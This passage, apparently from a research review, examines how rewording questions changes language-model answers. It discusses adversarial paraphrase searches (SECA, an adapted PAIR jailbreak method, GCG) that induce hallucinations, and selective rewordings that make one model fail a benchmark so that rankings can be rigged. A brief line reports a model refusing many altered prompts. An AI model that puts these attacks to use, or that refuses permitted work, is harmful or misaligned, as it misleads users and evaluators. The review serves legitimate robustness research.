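where P(w | x′) is the probability that the model under attack gives to option w after reading x′. Each round of the search goes like this:

1. A small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-Nano) proposes several rewordings of each current candidate. Its instructions vary at random, so that it doesn't keep producing the same sentence.
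2. The model under attack reads each rewording, and the program records the probability of the wrong option.
3. Any rewording that beats the best one so far goes to a stronger model (GPT-4.1-Mini), which checks that it is equivalent to the original question.
4. The program keeps the most damaging rewordings that pass, and the next round starts from them.

The order of the steps saves money because the expensive check runs only on already promising rewordings. The checker must confirm that the original and reworded questions entail each other, that the rewording adds and omits nothing important, and that the meaning and correct answer are the same.

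Liang and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 academic and professional subjects. They kept 347 questions for which every model they planned to attack favoured the correct option. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that another model, GPT-4.1, classified as false or as misrepresenting the question. Their main measure was the share of questions with at least one success in 30 trials.

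For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, that share rose from 10.2% with the original wording to 36.9% with SECA's. For Llama-3-3B it rose from 48.2% to 80.3%, and for Llama-3-8B from 63.5% to 81.2%. The figures for the original wording are high partly because a single hallucination in 30 trials is enough for a question to count. Llama-3-8B favoured the right answer to every question, but still hallucinated at least once on nearly two thirds of them with the original wording. Only the difference, about 18 points, can be an effect of the paraphrases. Two small commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, mostly stayed below 10% with the original wording, and SECA added at least 20 points in most subjects.

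SECA's main drawback is the number of queries it requires. With five candidates, ten rewordings of each, and 30 rounds, a single question would take 1,500 queries to the model under attack. SECA also requires the probabilities of individual tokens (the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time), which not every company provides.

Its more serious weakness is the equivalence check. Liang and colleagues report a semantic error of zero for SECA, but they measured it with the same checker that had approved the rewordings during the search, so this result was almost guaranteed. When two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, it had approved every pair they considered equivalent, but one reviewer disagreed with 23% of its approvals and the other with 32%. The published percentages would fit a sample of just 52 pairs, so these error rates are rough. The share of invalid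 rewordings may be even higher among those SECA finally selects, because a search for wrong answers favours rewordings that change the question's meaning.

### Searching with answers alone

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, adapted SECA to models that return only text. They gave each model a passage and a question, changed only the question, and counted a response as a failure if it wasn't faithful to the passage. A judge model scored each response on five yes-or-no criteria, which replaced token probabilities, and the search kept the equivalent rewording whose response scored worst.

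They also adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method in which an attacking model uses feedback on its last attempt to write the next one. The attacker earns points for eliciting unfaithful responses and is penalized heavily if a second judge decides that the question has changed.

The adapted SECA turned between 10% (GPT-5-chat) and 40% (MiniMax-M2.1) of faithful answers unfaithful on a set of general passages, and between 16% and 51% on long company filings. On a third set, the range was 47% to 70%, with GPT-5-mini doing worst. PAIR found fewer failures in most cases, but on the general passages it turned 24% of GPT-5-chat's faithful answers unfaithful, compared with 10% for SECA. One search method can therefore miss many of the failures that another would find.

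The passages in the third set are deliberately false, to test whether a model will follow a document that contradicts common knowledge. A "failure" there may therefore mean that the model reverted to the true answer. For example, one passage claims that the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils isn't infectious. After PAIR's rewording, MiniMax-M2.1 correctly called it a transmissible cancer, and the judge marked this as unfaithful.

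Some of the printed rewordings aren't equivalent to the original questions. For example, "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" became "What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" The passage names one fault as the first suspect and another as the main cause identified days later, so "leading theory" could refer to the second. The model replied that it couldn't answer from the passage, and this counted as a successful attack. Two people checked 150 examples, and they agreed with the judge less on equivalence (Cohen's κ of 0.68 and 0.64) than on faithfulness (0.80 and 0.86), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

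The samples are also small. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 examples per dataset, but every accuracy they give for these commercial models is an even number of percentage points, which suggests they used only 50. They tested mainly small models that don't reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

More access to the model didn't produce better paraphrases. On open models, Sharma and colleagues tried GCG, a gradient-based search that needs the model's weights, and restricted it to swapping words for similar ones. Against Llama-3.1-8B on the company filings, it succeeded on 4.7% of questions, compared with 34% for a version of SECA that used only output probabilities. Gradients help to choose the next word to swap, but not to write a fluent sentence. The most successful method in that comparison, at 64%, put up to three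 meaningless tokens at the end of the question without rewording it.

### Rewordings that hurt one model more than others

All of these searches choose rewordings based on how one model responds, so the results may be unusually hard for that model but not for others. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to produce this imbalance on purpose. They searched for changes to 285 MMLU questions that would make a chosen model fail while the other models still answered correctly. They left the answer options unchanged.

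Their simplest method replaced single words, with the help of the chosen model's own probabilities. Before any changes, Qwen2-7B led with 74%, followed by Llama-3.1-8B with 69% and Mistral-7B with 59%. After an attack on Qwen2-7B, it scored 52%, Llama-3.1-8B 60% and Mistral-7B 51%. The leader had dropped to second place, one point above last. When Dubrovsky and colleagues accepted only edits that spared the other two models, Qwen2-7B fell to 47%, below Mistral-7B's 51%. (The figure for Llama-3.1-8B in that run comes from college chemistry alone, so it can't be compared.)

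It is unclear whether the edited questions kept their original meaning. The edits had to pass automatic checks on meaning and grammar, but Dubrovsky and colleagues say that such word replacements "can subtly alter meaning".

They also tried whole-sentence paraphrases, which are closer to this report's subject. A separate model wrote several versions of each question, and they scored each version by whether it made Qwen2.5-7B fail without changing the other models' answers. They then trained the paraphrasing model to prefer its most selective paraphrases over its least selective ones, and repeated the process. This method needs only the answers of the model under attack, and most of the work is in training the paraphrasing model before the attack. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 75% with the untrained paraphrasing model and to 71% after three rounds of training. The other models' accuracy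 changed less, although Llama-3.1-8B was still 4 points below its starting score after the second round.

These paraphrases didn't change the ranking, because Qwen2.5-7B had started 17 points ahead. But a 10-point loss, about 28 questions out of 285, would be enough to reorder models that score close together, as leading models often do. When the method was used to help Qwen2.5-7B instead, its score rose to 86% while Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 points.

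Someone who publishes a "refreshed" version of a benchmark could favour one company's model by choosing rewordings that make its competitors fail, and readers of the questions might not notice. Researchers can also bias a comparison unintentionally if they collect the rewordings that broke one model and then test several models on that set, which puts the first model at a disadvantage. To avoid this, they can choose rewordings without using any of the models being compared, as Gan and Ng did for their 1,062 ordinary paraphrases, or run the same search with the same number of queries against each model separately.

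## How much do models lose when questions are reworded?

A single rewording that isn't designed to cause errors has typically lowered the accuracy of small and mid-sized models by five to ten points. The worst of several rewordings lowers accuracy far more, and can eliminate most of a model's score. But some of that larger drop would occur even if wording had no effect on the model.

### One ordinary rewording

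Navarro Carranza tested two small open models on ARC, the collection of multiple-choice science questions that Clark and colleagues assembled. Each model wrote the paraphrases for the other, so that neither had to answer questions phrased in its own style. Accuracy fell in all four comparisons:

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | easier | 90% | 84% | 6 |
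| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | harder | 89% | 83% | 7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | easier | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | harder | 75% | 69% | 6 |

(The seven-point drop comes from unrounded figures.)

Each row is based on about 300 questions, so the margins of error are wide. If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, accuracy would drop by six points, with a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. Even so, four drops are hard to attribute to chance.

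The set-up could bias the result either way. When a paraphrase kept failing the automatic checks, Navarro Carranza used the original wording instead, which makes the drop look smaller. But he also found that some paraphrases added or left out information, and that some errors seemed to come from the strict answer format. Both problems could make the drop look larger.

Lunardi and colleagues ran a much bigger test, with 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions, and the answer options stayed the same. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower than on the original questions, five scored about the same and one scored higher. These counts show the direction of the effect better than its size, because with so many questions even a small drop is enough to count a model as scoring lower.

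Mean accuracy across models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on a paraphrase, a loss of around five points. The paper doesn't report an average drop, and this estimate is rough because the two means may not cover exactly the same questions.

Six of the models probably make the estimate too low. Their scores are nearly the same as one another's on every benchmark (such as 22% on ARC's harder questions and 23% on MMLU), as if each model always picked the same option number. Rewording the question can't lower the accuracy of a model that does this. Leaving these six out would raise the average loss to nearly six points. They may also explain why the most consistent of the smaller models tended to be the least accurate, while accuracy and consistency rose together among the larger models.

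The answers changed more often than the drop in accuracy suggests. A typical model gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

The models' rankings changed little when questions were reworded. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. But the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were already far apart. The result gives less assurance about the order of models that score within a point or so of each other, like the top two, Mistral Large (87%) and Qwen2.5-72B (86%). It also applies only to rewordings written without regard to any particular model, unlike those that Dubrovsky and colleagues selected to hurt Qwen2-7B's performance.

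*Say It Another Way* (2025) sorted paraphrases by type and found that certain types shifted performance substantially, though the overall averages barely reflected this.

### Newer and larger models

Results for frontier models are thinner, and few of them come from ordinary rewording. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. But they told their paraphrase generator to look for weaknesses, and suggested confusing styles such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that turned wrong, after one paraphrase and after at least one of five, on three sets of factual questions:

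| Model | SimpleQuestions, one / five | PopQA, one / five | TruthfulQA, one / five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% / 50.3% | 49.8% / 65.4% | 41.9% / 55.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |

GPT-5 is much steadier under rewording than DeepSeek-R1 or Llama-3.1-8B. After a single paraphrase, DeepSeek-R1 failed about as often as the far smaller Llama, so reasoning at length doesn't guarantee stability. But DeepSeek-R1's failures were concentrated in fewer questions. On SimpleQuestions, four more paraphrases raised its failure rate from 38% to 50%, while Llama's doubled.

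These percentages are shares of the questions that a model first answered correctly, so they aren't drops in accuracy. GPT-5's 9.9% on SimpleQuestions amounts to about 539 questions out of 9,910, or 5.4% of the whole set. If rewording also fixed some of its wrong answers, its accuracy fell by less than 5.4 percentage points.

An ordinary paraphrase had a milder effect on DeepSeek-R1 in *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026). The researchers reworded one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.1% of them. Some of those changes will have been from wrong to right, or from one wrong option to another. The figure was a baseline for a different experiment, in which the researchers switched the patient's gender and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. The gender switch therefore had about the same effect as an ordinary paraphrase,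 though without the baseline it would have looked like sensitivity to gender.

Overall accuracy can also change little while many individual answers switch between right and wrong. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of equivalent logic questions. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the equivalents, but got both versions right only 54.6% of the time. Its answers went from right to wrong on about 15% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 17%. GPT-5 scored 94.1% on the originals and 87.1% on the equivalents, and got both versions right 83.6% of the time.

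The equivalent versions in these pairs shuffled the names and the order of the premises as well as changing the wording. Some of the switching may also be variation that would have occurred if the same question had been run twice. Switching was much more common on harder problems. On chains of statements about who is in front of or behind whom, GPT-5 gave the same answer to both versions at least 87.9% of the time for chain lengths up to 128, but only 67.0% at 1,024. At that length, the agreement between its answers was only slightly better than chance (κ of 0.16).

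Other results also suggest that stronger models answer more consistently. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Qwen3 gave nearly uniform answers to rephrased yes-or-no questions, while Llama-3.1's answers were closer to an even split. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested later models on competition mathematics, but it changed the structure of the text instead of rewording it, so its results don't show how much these models would lose on an ordinary paraphrase. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, compared with 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused many of the altered prompts.

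### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao and colleagues measured worst-case performance on their benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval. It contains 100 requests from a shortened version of AlpacaEval, the instruction set that Dubois and colleagues used. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected every one for meaning and fluency. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the reference responses and judged the tested models' responses against them.

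The table gives each model's win-rates, averaged over the 100 requests. The last three columns cover all eleven wordings:

| Model | Original | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.32 | 15.27 | 4.42 | 36.60 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 17.46 | 19.96 | 5.44 | 39.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.56 | 21.82 | 4.22 | 45.26 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.61 | 19.52 | 5.42 | 43.54 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.48 | 23.97 | 4.83 | 52.05 |
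| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.57 | 31.04 | 8.73 | 62.38 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.23 | 29.18 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

With the best wording of each request, Llama-2-70B-chat did slightly better than the reference model, which was far stronger overall, but with the worst wording it almost always lost. The best and worst wordings differed from request to request, and Cao and colleagues had little success in predicting them.

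One request gave the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" and asked whether the email was spam. Llama-2-7B-chat answered that it probably was, and won with a score of 0.9922. When the request instead asked the model to examine the "email topic", it answered that the email was probably not spam and scored 0.0005.

That example is a flip in the ordinary sense, but many of RobustAlpacaEval's requests, such as those for advertising keywords or a short piece of fiction, have no correct answer. The benchmark therefore measures how well models follow instructions in general, and its figures can't be used to estimate the share of factual questions a model would get wrong.

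Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models are better on average but no more robust, because the standard deviation of win rates across wordings rose from 13.3 for Llama-2-7B-chat to 15.6 for the 70B version. But a win rate can't go below zero, so the 7B model, which averages 20%, has less room to vary than the 70B model, which averages 29%. The 70B model's worst win rate was 32% of its average, slightly better than the 7B model's 28%.

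### How much of the worst case is chance?

Adding a wording can lower a model's worst score but never raise it. Cao and colleagues show this by averaging Llama-2-70B-chat's results over every possible combination of wordings of each size:

| Number of wordings | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 |
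| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 |

Adding a second wording lowers the worst score by about eight points, and adding an eleventh lowers it by about half a point. Cao and colleagues take this flattening as a sign that ten paraphrases are enough. But the score was still falling at eleven wordings, so 9.38 is the worst score for those eleven, and the model could score lower on others.

Random errors alone would produce a curve of the same shape. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p each time, regardless of the wording, and that its errors are independent of one another. The probability that it answers all n wordings correctly is

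worst-case performance = pⁿ.

Suppose each answer has an independent 90% chance of being correct, whatever the wording. The model's worst-case score, the share of questions it gets right in every wording, would be 59% (0.9⁵) for five wordings and 31% (0.9¹¹) for eleven. Its average would stay at 90%, and it would almost certainly get each question right at least once. With eleven wordings, a tester would find a gap of nearly 70 points between its worst-case and best-case scores, although the wording had no effect. Even a model that was right 99% of the time would have a worst-case score of only about 90% for eleven wordings.

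The same reasoning applies to win-rates. The lowest of eleven random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the highest is about 1.6 above it. Llama-2-70B-chat's mean was 29.2 and its standard deviation across wordings was 15.6, so random draws would give a worst score of about 4 and a best score of about 54. The actual scores were 9 and 55. The worst score therefore adds little to what the standard deviation shows. Neither shows whether the variation came from the wording, randomness in the model's responses or the judge.

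To separate these, a tester can ask one wording as many times as there are paraphrases:

effect of wording = worst score over n repeats of one wording − worst score over n different wordings.

A large difference would mean that wording affects the results more than ordinary variation does. The repeats should cover several wordings, because a single one might give unusually steady results.

Cao and colleagues don't compare their results with repeats of the original wording, and they give no error bars. Liang and colleagues did make this comparison in their SECA experiments, where the repeats accounted for most of Llama-3-8B's hallucinations. Yang and colleagues also asked unchanged prompts repeatedly, but on a different medical dataset from the one they used for their 14.1% figure.

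The clearest published comparison of variation across repeats and across paraphrases comes from outside question answering. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that use images of a task to score its progress towards a written instruction. The researchers ran the same query ten times for each of 300 combinations of images and instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeats, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Run-to-run variation would therefore account for only about 3% of the variance across paraphrases (0.09²/0.52²). A similar result for factual questions would be strong evidence that worst-case losses come from the rewording rather than from run-to-run variation.

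The noise can be larger. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) cites earlier research in which repeated runs of identical inputs varied by up to 10%, which is as large as the biggest drop in the ARC test.

Navarro Carranza and Lunardi and colleagues both avoided this problem by always taking the model's most probable answer. Yu and colleagues also report switching off random sampling, and conclude that any new error must come from the paraphrase. That conclusion is reasonable for a model running on the researchers' own computers, but less certain for models like GPT-5 that they could reach only through a company's servers, because, as *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* points out, providers don't guarantee identical outputs for the same input.

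Switching off the randomness also leaves the tester unable to tell from a changed answer how far the model's probabilities moved. A model might give the right option a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%. Almost any edit could reverse that order, and the tester would record the same flip as if the probability of the right option had fallen from 99% to 1%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities themselves, which also reveals shifts too small to change the answer.

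### Does the scoring create the losses?

Some of the apparent loss may come from rigid scoring, since exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its phrasing. A reworded question that changes only the style of the model's response can therefore lower the score even though the answer is still correct.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the way answers are marked explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer. They marked the results with each benchmark's conventional method, such as comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. They also had a language model read each response and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

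The difference was sometimes enormous. On ARC's harder questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues give the range in this case as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates, and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

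The rankings of the four open models on the same questions also became more consistent. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50.

A judge isn't always necessary. On mathematics problems, a conventional program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. This supports Hua and colleagues' diagnosis, since the trouble came from rigid marking rather than automatic marking in general.

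The objection probably applies, at least partly, to Lunardi and colleagues' results. They required each model to reply with only the number of an option, and took whichever token had the highest probability. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% on ARC's harder questions in their test, but averaged about 83% when Hua and colleagues used a judge. The two tests used different prompts and selections of questions, but a 17-point gap still suggests that Lunardi and colleagues' method missed many correct answers that the model could have given. This would lower the scores on all wordings, and would exaggerate the drop from paraphrasing if paraphrases made the model less likely to begin with a bare number.

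It is harder to tell how far the objection applies to Yu and colleagues' results. They scored answers by exact matching on PopQA and with a language model on the other two datasets. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on PopQA, as expected if the objection applies, but GPT-5 did better there than on SimpleQuestions.

Hua and colleagues' own human check limits their argument that templates hardly matter. They asked people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question answered under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, people gave the same verdict on all 12 answers, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence for their argument. For the other 27%, people judged the model right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the share of questions with mixed verdicts was 48%.

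This is compatible with their very small standard deviations, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC's harder questions barely changed between templates, yet people who checked 50 questions found that its answers to seven of them were right under some templates and wrong under others. Good marking can therefore make a benchmark score nearly independent of the prompt while the individual answers, which matter to a user asking one question, still vary.

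The experiment also did not change the wording of the questions. It shows that models handle different instructions around a question well, but they could still answer less accurately when someone rewords the question itself.

A language model used as a judge also reads a prompt, so its verdicts can depend on wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that one wording of the judge's instructions may favour a new model over an old one, while an equally valid wording reverses the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two different judging prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, and one of the two prompts also asked the judge to work step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that judges give inconsistent verdicts even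 on identical prompts, so tests of judges need repeated runs, as tests of question answering do.

This weakness does limited damage to Hua and colleagues' argument because their judge only had to compare a response with a known correct answer, which is easier than choosing the better of two responses. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC's harder questions, the average accuracy of each of the seven models changed by no more than one percentage point. The weakness is a bigger problem for RobustAlpacaEval, where every score is one judge's estimate of which response is better. If those estimates are inconsistent, some of the 45-point gap between Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst scores comes from the judge. Having the judge score the same pair of responses several times would show how much.

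## Why does a rewording change the answer?

Researchers have offered several explanations, more than one of which can be true, for changed answers that aren't due to chance, scoring errors or a change in the question's meaning. A model may match words between the question and the passage instead of working out what the question means. It may do better with phrasings that were common in its training data, or it may have memorised benchmark questions in their published wording. Two wordings may also produce different internal states that lead to different answers. Most of the evidence comes from models' answers rather than from how they compute them, and *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) still describes the findings on paraphrases as "largely behavioral".

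### Word overlap

If a model answers by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question, a rewording should lower accuracy mainly when it uses words found near a wrong answer. Gan and Ng's 2019 results fit this prediction well. Paraphrases written to match the wrong part of the passage, like the Doctor Who question, lowered accuracy far more than ordinary ones. But the two sets used different questions, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. A cleaner test would reword each question twice, once with words from near the wrong answer and once with equally unusual words that appear nowhere in the passage.

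Word overlap can't explain failures on questions that come without a passage, such as the factual questions Yu and colleagues used to test GPT-5. It also doesn't explain why Ribeiro and colleagues could change some of BiDAF's answers by doubling the question mark, since the extra mark matches nothing in the passage.

### Wordings that add a step

Some paraphrases keep the meaning but leave the model with more to work out. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* separates this effect from that of reordering. Reordering the premises of a logic question changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting the premises, which included stating relations the other way round (as in "Ben is behind Ann" for "Ann is in front of Ben"), lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.

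Negation also reduced consistency in all four models tested with it. Qwen3.5-27B's results agreed on 75.2% of pairs when only the syntax differed, but on 60.2% when one version used negation.

These rewordings are equivalent to the originals by any reasonable test, so the failures are genuine flips. But a reader has to restate "Ben is behind Ann" as "Ann is in front of Ben" before linking it to a statement about who is in front of Ann. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore arise because the reworded questions are harder, and people would probably make more mistakes on them too.

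### Familiar phrasing

Models may also handle common phrasings better than rare ones. Ribeiro and colleagues' rule that changed "What" to "Which" is a clear example, because the model's training data contained no questions beginning with "Which". Modern language models are trained on far more varied text, so gaps that large should be rare.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds a similar effect in answer options. It rewords the options and compares the probability the model assigns to the text of each one. Some correct answers, such as "mutualism", had scored highest partly because they were short and common, and they lost once reworded. Other rewordings helped. A model that had missed the correct option "charge of -3" chose it when it was reworded as "negative three charge". English scores fell slightly, while Spanish scores stayed level because the translated options were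 already wordier and less idiomatic. These results are good evidence about this scoring method, which favors common phrases, but weaker evidence about models that write their own answers.

For whole prompts, the usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. If a prompt has n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

so a low value means that the model found the text predictable. Earlier research had reported that prompts with lower perplexity generally worked better. Cao and colleagues tested this on RobustAlpacaEval by correlating perplexity with the Llama models' scores separately for each request. About 45% of the correlations were weak or absent (at most 0.3 in either direction). The rest were split almost evenly between positive and negative, so choosing the most predictable wording would have hurt about as often as it helped.

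With only eleven wordings per request, chance alone would put roughly 60% of the correlations in the weak group. The actual share was lower, which hints that perplexity matters for some requests, though not in the same direction for all of them. All eleven wordings were fluent, so the test doesn't show whether perplexity matters for very strange phrasing.

Cao and colleagues also tried Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text. Researchers use it to detect whether a model was trained on a text, since a memorised text should contain few tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Its correlations with performance were weakly positive and not statistically significant.

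### Memorised questions

Popular benchmarks are public, so their questions may be in a model's training data. A model that memorised a question and its answer should do better on the published wording than on paraphrases. When a paraphrase changes the model's answer, the change should therefore usually be from right to wrong.

Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question can also turn incorrect answers into correct ones, and that this happened often. They compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 11.3% of GPT-4.1's correct answers became incorrect by this measure, and 7.2% of its other answers became correct. Because the second group is larger, the two counts are nearly equal, at about 45 and 46 of the 1,040 questions. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't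 be the only explanation.

That conclusion is sound, but memorisation could still cause some flips. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models in their main comparison scored lower on average across the wordings than on the original, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Memorisation would explain a loss in every model, but bad paraphrases could too. Human reviewers disputed some of the mathematics pairs, and a problem that no longer has the listed answer will lower every model's score about equally. The losses were similar for GPT-4.1 (4.3 points) and Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model (4.4 points).

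Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same paraphrase test on questions written after the models finished training. If memorisation causes the one-sided loss, the loss should disappear on these questions.

### Changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a hidden state for every token, which is a long list of numbers, and it uses the last token's final hidden state to choose the next word. If two wordings lead to different answers, and randomness isn't the cause, their hidden states must differ. Any other explanation, such as unfamiliar phrasing, would therefore have to act through this drift in the internal representation. Experiments need to test whether the size of the drift provides useful information.

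Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approached this mathematically. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and y the correct option. For small differences,

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, approximately.

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the hidden state. If the product of the gradient and the distance between two prompts' hidden states is close to zero, the prompts must give nearly the same probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, so the product increased. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers.

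The distances in that comparison aren't on the same scale. The image classifier's vectors were all scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 can't have come from vectors scaled that way. Hidden states in language models usually get longer in later layers, which increases the distances between them even if their directions stay the same. A high upper bound also allows a large difference in output but doesn't cause one.

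In their second experiment, they ran one prompt, overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, this reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73 at three quarters. At three quarters, the difference in probability was therefore a factor of about 2, down from about 12. The difference fell in all 11 models they tested, none larger than 4 billion parameters.

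This shows that the effect of the wording passes through these states. Liu and Chu also take it as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity, but giving a model another prompt's internal state should make its output more like that prompt's output, whatever made the states differ. Liu and Chu also mostly varied the instructions around a question, not the question itself.

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines one failure more closely. Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the right answer was 10. The model answered 14 under the original instruction, 8 under two other wordings, and 10 under another two. The researchers then read off which number the hidden state favoured just before layer 26, a late layer. It favoured 10 under both the original instruction, where the model went on to output 14, and a "how many" wording,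 where the model output 10.

In this case, the model computed the right number, then lost it under one wording but not the other. The researchers place the trigger somewhere before layer 26, but they couldn't reduce it to a single mechanism. The study tested one small model on one task with five wordings, so it shows how a wording failure can happen inside a model, but not how often wording failures happen this way.

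### Predicting the worst wording

A good explanation should help identify in advance which wordings will worsen the answer. Apart from perplexity and Min-K% Prob, Cao and colleagues tried two methods that draw on the model itself. For the first, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from Llama-2-7B-chat's hidden states which of two wordings of a request would get the better response. Its accuracy was near 50%, the same as guessing, both on new wordings of familiar requests and on entirely new requests.

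The second method was to ask the model. Cao and colleagues showed it two wordings, in both orders, and asked which would help it give the better response:

| Share of correct choices | ChatGPT | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two wordings | 50.2% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 53.0% |
| Best wording against worst | 51.0% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 58.9% |

Only the 70B model's 58.9% stands out. It comes from about 100 pairs, which gives a margin of error of nearly ten points, so it may be due to chance.

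Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, did find a signal in the hidden states. They ran the same 100 requests through Llama-2-13B-chat, took the last token's hidden state at layer 20 of 40 as the embedding of each wording, and scored the responses with a separate reward model. For each request, they measured the distance between the embeddings of the original and of its worst paraphrase. This distance correlated with the loss in score, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.36. (Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, with 0 for no relation and 1 for identical order.)

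The correlation of 0.36 is probably real, but with 100 requests the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5. If the data roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that for two requests picked at random, the one with the larger distance also has the larger loss about 62% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but a user still can't reliably predict from the distance whether a particular rewording will do harm.

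The two results also come from different comparisons. Cao and colleagues asked which wording of the same request would do worse. Fu and Barez compared different requests, after finding the worst paraphrase of each. Long or complicated requests might have both larger distances and larger losses, which would produce a correlation even if distance were useless for ranking the ten paraphrases of any one request.

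Fu and Barez also report that, on average, the worst paraphrase was farther from the original than two paraphrases of the same request were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble the original. It would be fairer to compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with that of the harmless paraphrases. They nevertheless based a training method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, on the result.

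### Do models share the same bad wordings?

Cao and colleagues found little sign that certain phrasings are bad regardless of the model. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama models in only 2% of cases, and for both Gemma models in 13%. Across all seven models, the overlap was close to zero.

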